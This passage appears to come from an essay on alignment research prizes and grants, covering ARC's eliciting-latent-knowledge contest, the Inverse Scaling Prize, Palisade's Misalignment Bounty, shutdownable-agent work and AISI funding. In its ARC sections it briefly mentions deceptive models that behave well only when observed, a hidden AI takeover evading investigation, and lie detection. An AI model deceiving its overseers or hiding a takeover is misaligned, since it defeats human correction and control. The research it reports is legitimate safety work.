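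The organizers explained the decline differently. One thought that novelty had attracted many of the early entrants. He considered prestige a stronger incentive than the money, but a prize with fewer entries has less prestige and so attracts even fewer. A reader disagreed, arguing that fewer entries also mean a better chance of winning, so the number should settle somewhere above zero. The reader suggested continuing until a round produced nothing worth a prize, at which point the organizers could cancel without losing much.

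Both effects are plausible, and four rounds are too few to tell which is stronger. The organizer who proposed closing the prize gave a more personal reason, that "it's not fun to work on a project without growth," and he had no good ideas for making it grow. By the end of the discussion, he had concluded that the money would probably be better spent on helping beginners than on a prize for the best work.

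Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize within a month and asked people to pester him if he didn't. People reminded him several times, but someone who later looked through his posts could not find the write-up. So the sponsors of the longest-running of these prizes seem never to have published their own account of what it achieved, although they had read every entry and corresponded with many of the entrants.

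### What ARC wanted from its contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was more interested in people. It consisted of only Christiano and Xu when the contest began, and Karnofsky, who was on its board, wrote that the contest existed mostly to find researchers it might hire. ARC also held a hiring round in early 2022. In the contest announcement, ARC gave the broader aim of helping people understand its research method, and described attempting the problem as a good way to "get into ARC's headspace."

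Karnofsky encouraged people to enter even if they would never work there. He thought that a lack of theoretical progress was holding back the rest of the field, because funders and campaigners who wanted to help could do little while nobody knew how hard alignment would be. He also thought that people who had struggled with the theory themselves would be better at deciding which experts to trust, much as a donor learns something from visiting a charity. In his view, the contest was a good place to start because there was little earlier research to read, the report gave examples of moves and countermoves, and ARC had invited naive questions. He passed on ARC's worry that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

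He expected most entrants to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. One reader, a manager at a nonprofit who had never done technical research on AI safety, announced plans to take a week off work to try for the prize.

At a high level, most of the contest's 197 proposals explored approaches that the Alignment Research Center had also considered. The center reported that several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before.

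This is a disappointing return on $274,000 for a sponsor that wants ideas, though it matters less to one that wants to hire. The overlap also suggests that ARC had probably not missed an obvious approach, since many entrants arrived at the same handful. But their starting points were not entirely independent, because every entrant was expected to read a long report that set out ARC's way of thinking.

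People who won nothing also learned from the contest. One entrant wrote in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's first-round results that he had spent a lot of time on what seemed to be blind alleys, which might or might not reflect on his fitness for the field. He said he had learned some basics of modern machine learning along the way.

### What the winners did next

Sam Marks, who won the largest prize, is the clearest example of a newcomer who stayed. When he entered, he was working on a doctorate in pure mathematics at Harvard. His homepage, *Samuel Marks*, lists his subjects as p-adic Hodge theory and prismatic cohomology, which are unrelated to AI. In the summer of 2022, a few months after the contest, he joined the first full-scale class of MATS, a program in which established researchers supervise newcomers to AI safety. MATS's *Sam Marks* lists 31 fellows in that class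 and seven mentors from organizations that included ARC. He finished his doctorate in May 2023 and then did research at Northeastern University on the inner workings of language models.

He now leads a team at Anthropic whose aim is close to the subject of the contest. The team wants to oversee AI systems by checking the processes behind their behavior for anything suspicious, rather than by judging whether the behavior looks good. One of its problems, according to the MATS page *Samuel Marks*, is to detect when a language model is lying in cases where this is hard to tell from its inputs and outputs alone. In 2025 he posted work on eliciting secret knowledge from language models and on testing lie detection methods, both listed on his forum page, *Sam Marks*.

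The contest may have started this mathematician's career in alignment, sped it up or made no difference. The order of events is consistent with the prize having helped, and $20,000 is a strong signal to a graduate student that he is good at something. But he entered in the contest's first two weeks, so he was already interested in alignment, and MATS might have accepted him without the prize.

Jacob Hilton did what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped a winner would do, but his case is weaker evidence that the contest drew in someone new. He was already an AI researcher at OpenAI when he entered, so ARC might well have hired him anyway. He won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000. ARC now lists him as a full-time researcher, and he is its vice president of research. He has since worked on estimating the probability of rare behavior in a neural network. His talk *Low probability estimation*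 describes an approach that uses the network's internal structure, which beat running the network many times and counting how often the behavior occurs.

These two are also the easiest winners to trace, since both stayed in the field and publish under their own names. Seven people received first-round awards, one of them anonymously. A fair estimate would need the histories of all seven and of the 18 others who entered that round, and ARC has not published those histories.

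### Eliciting latent knowledge since 2022

After the results, Xu described eliciting latent knowledge as an unsolved problem on which ARC was making rapid progress. He thought ARC was on track to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem was hard. ARC changed its approach that year, but the new approach differed from most of the contest proposals.

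*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), returns to the example of the diamond in the vault. ARC had previously looked for a reporter that would translate the predictor's knowledge into answers, but now it wanted to explain why the predictor forecasts what it does. On ordinary days, the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. If a forecast shows a diamond for some other reason, such as a photograph taped over the lens, the usual explanation doesn't account for the forecast, and the owners can treat it as suspicious without knowing what the thief did.

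This requires a precise account of what an explanation is. ARC's paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* took up that question, which ARC called central to its approach to the problem at the time. Hilton's later overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, says that some approaches in the original report are related to this work but that ARC has stopped pursuing most of them. Many entrants had tried to repair those approaches.

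By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had moved further from the original question. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic and then train it until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimate has to come from the model's weights. ARC does not want to assume that a model's unobserved behavior resembles its observed behavior, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it is observed.

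An example from number theory shows the difference. Give each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose that someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with a score of +1 and 480 with −1, which add up to 40. Ordinary sampling assumes that the other numbers are similar and estimates the average at

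40 / 1,000 = 0.04.

ARC's kind of estimator starts by presuming that the scores average zero and are unrelated to one another. The 1,000 known scores then reveal nothing about the rest, so the estimate is

40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004.

The presumption may be false. ARC is betting that whenever such an estimate is badly wrong, someone can find the reason and add it to the calculation.

There is no public sign that a contest entry led to any of this, and ARC traces its current estimators to older ideas about heuristic reasoning. But ARC still faces one obstacle from the contest. Several entries failed against scrambled human simulators, and in 2026 ARC worries that scrambled weights could defeat its own methods in the same way. Its answer is to watch the network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it forms. No contest proposal in the main published families worked like this.

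The original problem remains unsolved, and ARC is spending little time on it directly. According to the same 2026 account, detecting anomalies by their mechanism is "mostly on the back burner." Nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. For now, ARC is working on why models perform well at all.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 after some time away. In the comments on his *Returning to ARC* (2026), he explained how far the current plan would go. Its users could ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and that probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over. The exception is a takeover hidden so well that an investigation would find nothing, as with the thief who leaves perfect fake footage. He thought that asking about more thorough hypothetical investigations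 would help a great deal, but that people would eventually have to deal with the philosophical problem of referring to the causes of what they observe. ARC has not spent much time on that problem recently, because he expects finding explanations at all to be harder.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He is fairly sure that good explanations of neural networks exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is practical. ARC cannot yet fully explain even very small networks. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

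Critics doubt that explanations would capture the right things. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, one critic pointed out that an explanation can cover only so much, and saw no way for it to include a model's scheming while leaving out the countless other details that, like scheming, don't affect performance in training. Someone who had returned to ARC in 2026 replied that ARC now had much clearer and bolder answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

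Other groups, including Marks's team, have taken up the problem in an easier form by studying existing models instead of the worst case. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has a project named after the problem that tries to read what a model knows directly from its internal activity. This work is some evidence of attention, but ARC announced the prize only weeks after publishing its report, and the report alone might have led researchers to adopt the problem. Even *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, which mentions the contest, is mostly about the report.

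### Thornley's shutdown proposal after the award

The work that followed Elliott Thornley's winning entry in the AI Alignment Awards is easier to trace, because he kept developing the same idea. He had proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), he and four co-authors tried this on simple agents that moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to delay their shutdown.

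They put each agent in the same grid many times, and reduced the reward for coins whenever the agent repeated a length of run it had already chosen. Suppose, to simplify, that each repeat cuts the reward by 10%. After three short runs, a fourth short run earns 0.9³, or 73%, of its original reward, while a long run still earns the full amount. The agent does best by collecting as many coins as it can in every run and varying the length. The agents learned to do both, while agents rewarded only for coins tended to settle on one length.

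The experiment showed that the training method can work, which the judges could not have known in 2023. But these agents were tiny and could affect their shutdown only by pressing the button. They could not deceive anyone or make plans outside the grid.

Thornley returned to the theory in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). He proved that an agent with preferences only between runs of the same length will, under some further conditions, maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Such an agent would have no reason to give up anything for a better chance of staying on. The proof does not show that training a powerful model would produce an agent that meets the conditions.

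John Wentworth, who had judged the contest, and David Lorell criticized incomplete preferences in a 2023 post, *Why Not Subagents?*. They argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often do better by committing in advance to a way of filling them. The agent would then behave as if its preferences were complete, but Thornley's proposal depends on the gaps. Thornley had argued earlier that year that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid a series of losing trades if it never picks an option worse than one it has already turned down. This removes one reason for an agent to fill the gaps, but it does not settle whether a much more capable agent would keep them, which Thornley had listed as a weakness in his original entry.

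## Changing the design to make judging cheaper or fairer

When the judges gave Elliott Thornley the largest prize in the shutdown contest, they had only his argument to assess. The experiments came a year later. A sponsor can reduce some of this guesswork by asking entrants for evidence that it can check. The sponsor can also change when it pays, spread the risk of losing, or give grants instead. There is little research to guide these choices. The research group Rethink Priorities reviewed the literature on prizes and found relatively little about large prizes that set their criteria in advance.

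### Measuring part of an entry

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 used both measurements and a panel to judge entries. It offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. Sam Bowman, who criticized AI Alignment Awards for its subjective criteria, co-wrote the paper about the Inverse Scaling Prize.

Entrants to the contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) sent at least 300 test questions with answers, a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them, and an argument for why the task mattered. The organizers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by picking questions that only one family of models happened to get wrong. Because an entrant could make larger models appear to do worse by marking right answers as wrong, contractors also answered a sample of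 at least 50 questions from each winning task. The contractors agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98% of the time.

An anonymous panel made the awards, using six criteria.

| Criterion | Main evidence | Needed for a third prize | Needed for the grand prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the trend | Measurement | Roughly steady decline | Clear decline at every step |
| Generality | Measurement | Some public and some private models | All models tested |
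| Reproducibility | Measurement | A weaker effect when someone rebuilds the task | A similar or stronger effect |
| Coverage | Opinion | Several versions of the task | Almost all important versions |
| Novelty | Opinion | Somewhat surprising | Surprising and instructive |
| Importance | Opinion | Fairly convincing | Very convincing |

The contest drew 99 entries and paid 11 third prizes of $5,000, leaving $195,000 unspent. McKenzie and colleagues explain that no task met the standard for a larger prize, in particular because many did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world. Measurement ruled out some entries, but the larger prizes still depended largely on the panel's opinion.

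The measurements also needed interpretation. One winning task tested whether models could recognize a valid logical deduction. In the comments on *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*, a reader noticed that the correct answer always seemed to be "yes," so a model could get every question right or wrong without understanding any of them. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and think it probably explains why models tended to score either 100% or 0%.

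Some results also turned out to be temporary, though the judges had measured the trend correctly on the models they had. In their announcement, the Inverse Scaling Prize organizers hoped for problems that "won't go away with scale," but on 7 of the 11 winning tasks, performance began to recover in the largest models of Google's PaLM family.

The contest's two rounds also let entrants respond to the judges, which ARC's 2022 rules did not. First-round entrants received reviewers' comments and results from the private models, and could submit an improved version. Two of the four first-round winners updated their data. The panel has to do a second reading, but entrants can correct a misunderstanding before the final decision.

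Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran a much cheaper contest in 2025 for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, *Misalignment Bounty*, 2025). Each entrant supplied a prompt and a self-contained computing environment. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in that environment, and an AI judge searched the record for genuine misbehavior. People then analyzed the examples and chose the winners. Palisade received 295 entries in five weeks and made nine awards of $250 to $1,000, totaling $3,750. Its awards per entry came to about $13, compared with $1,390 for ARC's 2022 prize.

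Running an entry can show whether the behavior happens again, but most of Palisade's eight criteria still required opinion, such as whether the example was new, whether it could go viral, and whether non-experts would grasp the threat. Turtayev and colleagues concede that entrants could keep adjusting a scenario until it passed, which is different from finding an agent that misbehaves unprompted. But Palisade published the submissions, so outsiders can judge its choices, which they cannot do for most of the proposals ARC received.

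Neither procedure would work for most conceptual entries. Nobody can test whether Maximilian Snyder's impossibility proof matters by running it on a language model, and Thane Ruthenis won for understanding a problem, even though the judge did not find the proposal promising. Requiring a measured effect would exclude both entries and push other entrants toward work they could demonstrate on existing models.

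A sponsor can ask for a demonstration without ranking entries by it. ARC Prize, which has no connection with the Alignment Research Center, requires each paper in its 2026 *Paper Prize* contest to come with working code, but the code need not score well. It guarantees $75,000 for the top papers and has set aside another $375,000 that it may award to papers scoring above 4.5 out of 5 on its rubric. Judges then know that the method runs, so they can concentrate on whether the idea is good. A code requirement suits a proposed training method better than a new definition.

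### How ARC scores its later contest

ARC's 2026 estimation challenge relies mainly on measurement. AIcrowd lists $80,000 in second-phase prizes for the best scores, four times the judged prize. The challenge ranks teams by running one chosen entry from each on new networks that nobody has seen, to stop them from tuning their methods to the public test. If two teams finish very close together, it generates more networks.

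The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also uses the scores to reduce its reading. In its guidelines for the discretionary prize, ARC expects to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for the one whose new ideas improved most on known methods. Entrants must say how far they relied on language models, and ARC may skip a write-up that makes dubious claims with too much confidence. Reading in this order saves time, but ARC may miss a good idea in a low-scoring entry. This is a real risk because variations on sampling, which interest ARC less, did best in the first phase.

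Automatic scoring also needs checks against cheating. The Alignment Research Center warned from the start that entrants could hack the program that counts how much computation an algorithm uses. In the first phase, teams could use outside software if they accepted a deduction from their budget. For the second phase, AIcrowd banned outside software and cut each team's daily submission limit from 50 to 10. Automated checks look for violations, AI agents may examine suspicious code, and a person reviews any unresolved cases. People still have to make judgments, but they can usually agree more easily on whether a program cheats than on whether an idea is promising.

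Scored prizes give entrants little reason to explain their methods. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, reports that one entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that had beaten their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The survey concludes that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing." A sponsor that wants ideas therefore has a reason to keep a judged prize even when it has a good test for scoring entries.

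The write-ups can be exhausting to read. In the discussion of *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, a participant who had struggled with reports of 20 to 50 pages suggested a limit of about 10 pages, partly to encourage people to write more of the text themselves. A page limit costs the sponsor almost nothing. AI Alignment Awards had a stricter limit of 500 words.

### Standing offers, nominations and commitments

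Other proposals would keep the judges but change the terms of the prizes. Several came from reader comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement closing the AI Alignment Prize.

One reader suggested dropping the deadlines and paying whenever a piece of work passed a subjective threshold, so that researchers could finish an idea properly instead of rushing it or waiting for the next round. The reader thought prizes might start to work once they paid enough, regularly enough, for a productive researcher to live on. The AI Alignment Prize paid $60,000 over 14 months, about half of one salary if a researcher needs $100,000 a year.

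A standing offer also has drawbacks. Judges have to be available all year, and they assess each entry without a field to compare it with. Under one version of the proposal, the threshold would also move with the budget and the quality of submissions, so an essay that would win in March might lose in September. None of the four main contests made a standing offer. ARC's 2022 prize paid everyone who met its standard, but it had a deadline.

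Another reader wondered about accepting nominations instead of requiring authors to enter their own work. This would help people who underestimate their chances and save them the time of preparing an entry. But it would give judges more to read, and people tend to nominate well-known work. Max Harms's corrigibility prizes, for which he invited suggestions, are the closest thing to a trial. His preference for lesser-known researchers limits the bias toward famous names, but the result depends heavily on him.

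Readers also complained that the prize rewarded professionals for work they would have done anyway. One proposed splitting it into a conventional award to raise the field's prestige and a standing offer for people without other funding. The standing offer would pay the prize money minus any salary, grant or other prize the winner had already received for the work. Someone who had been paid $6,000 to write a paper would get $1,500 of a $7,500 prize, while an unpaid student would get all of it.

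Deducting entrants' salaries from their winnings would direct money to people who need it, but it might have prevented some of the best-documented additional work from the AI Alignment Prize, the winning pieces by Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy. Under that rule, they might have had little to gain from writing up their ideas. The sponsor would also have to decide how much of a year's salary paid for one essay, and entrants would have a reason to understate that share.

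A promise to keep paying for several years, which one of the prize's defenders wanted, would encourage longer projects. Continuing the AI Alignment Prize for three more years at the rate of its last round would have cost $120,000, twice what it had paid in total. The sponsor would also be less free to change a design that wasn't working. None of the four main contests made such a promise. Entrants would have to trust the sponsor's finances as well as its intentions, as the collapse of the Future Fund showed. Depositing the money with a third party would help. One disappointed entrant suggested a cheaper option, holding the contest about once every two years.

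### Selling shares of a prize

Most entrants go unpaid even when the sponsor is reliable. In March 2023, *Manifund x AI Worldviews* (Austin and Weinberg, 2023) announced a market where entrants in Open Philanthropy's essay contest could sell part of their possible winnings. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, ran the market independently of Open Philanthropy, which confirmed that entrants were allowed to use it.

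Manifund argued that steep prize schedules left writers whose essays were valuable but didn't win with nothing, and discouraged others from entering. It suggested that entrants sell a 10% to 20% share of their essay's potential winnings. In its example, Alice values her essay at $5,000 and sells Bob a 20% share for $1,000. She keeps the $1,000 whether or not she wins, and pays Bob $5,000 if she wins $25,000. Entrants could also describe an essay before writing it and see whether the offers made the work worthwhile.

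A fair price depends on the chance of winning. Manifund considered an author with a 5% chance of each size of prize, whose expected winnings are

0.05 × ($50,000 + $37,500 + $25,000) = $5,625.

That author has a 15% chance of winning something, but only 6 of the 135 entries won. Entries earned $1,667 on average, so a fair price for a fifth of one entry's winnings would have been $333. For 25 hours of work, that is about $13 an hour, which would make losing a little less painful but would hardly persuade anyone to enter.

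Few authors seem to have used the market. Manifund's *Prize rounds* lists 12 projects for the contest, but Manifund posted some essays itself, hoping their authors would claim them. The account that holds such essays, Manifund's *AI Worldviews*, still lists seven. If those seven are among the 12, authors posted or claimed at most five of the projects.

The low turnout is unsurprising, since only accredited investors, who must meet legal tests such as minimum wealth, could buy shares, and they had to predict the opinions of an anonymous panel. They also had reason to distrust sellers, since authors who doubt their own essays are the most eager to sell. *What happened to impact markets*, a retrospective on this kind of funding, concludes that it isn't worth the complication on a small scale, because few people have the skills to pick investments and coordination takes a lot of effort.

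This kind of market also doesn't change the judging. In a similar trial, investors backed 18 forecasting-related projects, hoping a funder would later buy the successful ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* explains that five judges set the final values, and the funder offered to pay the median. The investors took on the risk of failure, but their returns still depended on the judges' opinions.

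### Paying before the work

With a grant, the sponsor takes on that risk. The largest recent example in the field is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and charities.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, then shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals, and 60 received funding. The average award was about £450,000, roughly the total paid out by the four main contests.

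The two stages limited how much work unsuccessful applicants wasted, whereas everyone who loses a prize contest has already finished the work. About 700 of the unsuccessful applicants wrote only an initial application. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to develop a full proposal with help from a research sponsor, and at most 41 people or teams wrote one and were rejected.

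The screening was still a large job. AISI had planned to announce the shortlist one week after the deadline. At 15 minutes each, reading 800 applications takes 200 hours, a full week's work for five people, before any expert looks at a full proposal.

Experts also decide who gets grants, and in some ways their task is harder than judging a prize. A prize judge can look for flaws in a finished argument, while a grant reviewer has to guess whether a plan will lead to a good argument. Reviewers therefore consider the team, so the sponsor can't hide applicants' names from them. Grants are better for work that people can't afford to do unpaid, but a prize can reward a stranger whose idea would have seemed unconvincing as a plan.

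Applicants also depend on the sponsor to keep offering grants. When the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first awards in February 2026, AISI planned to open a second round that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants.
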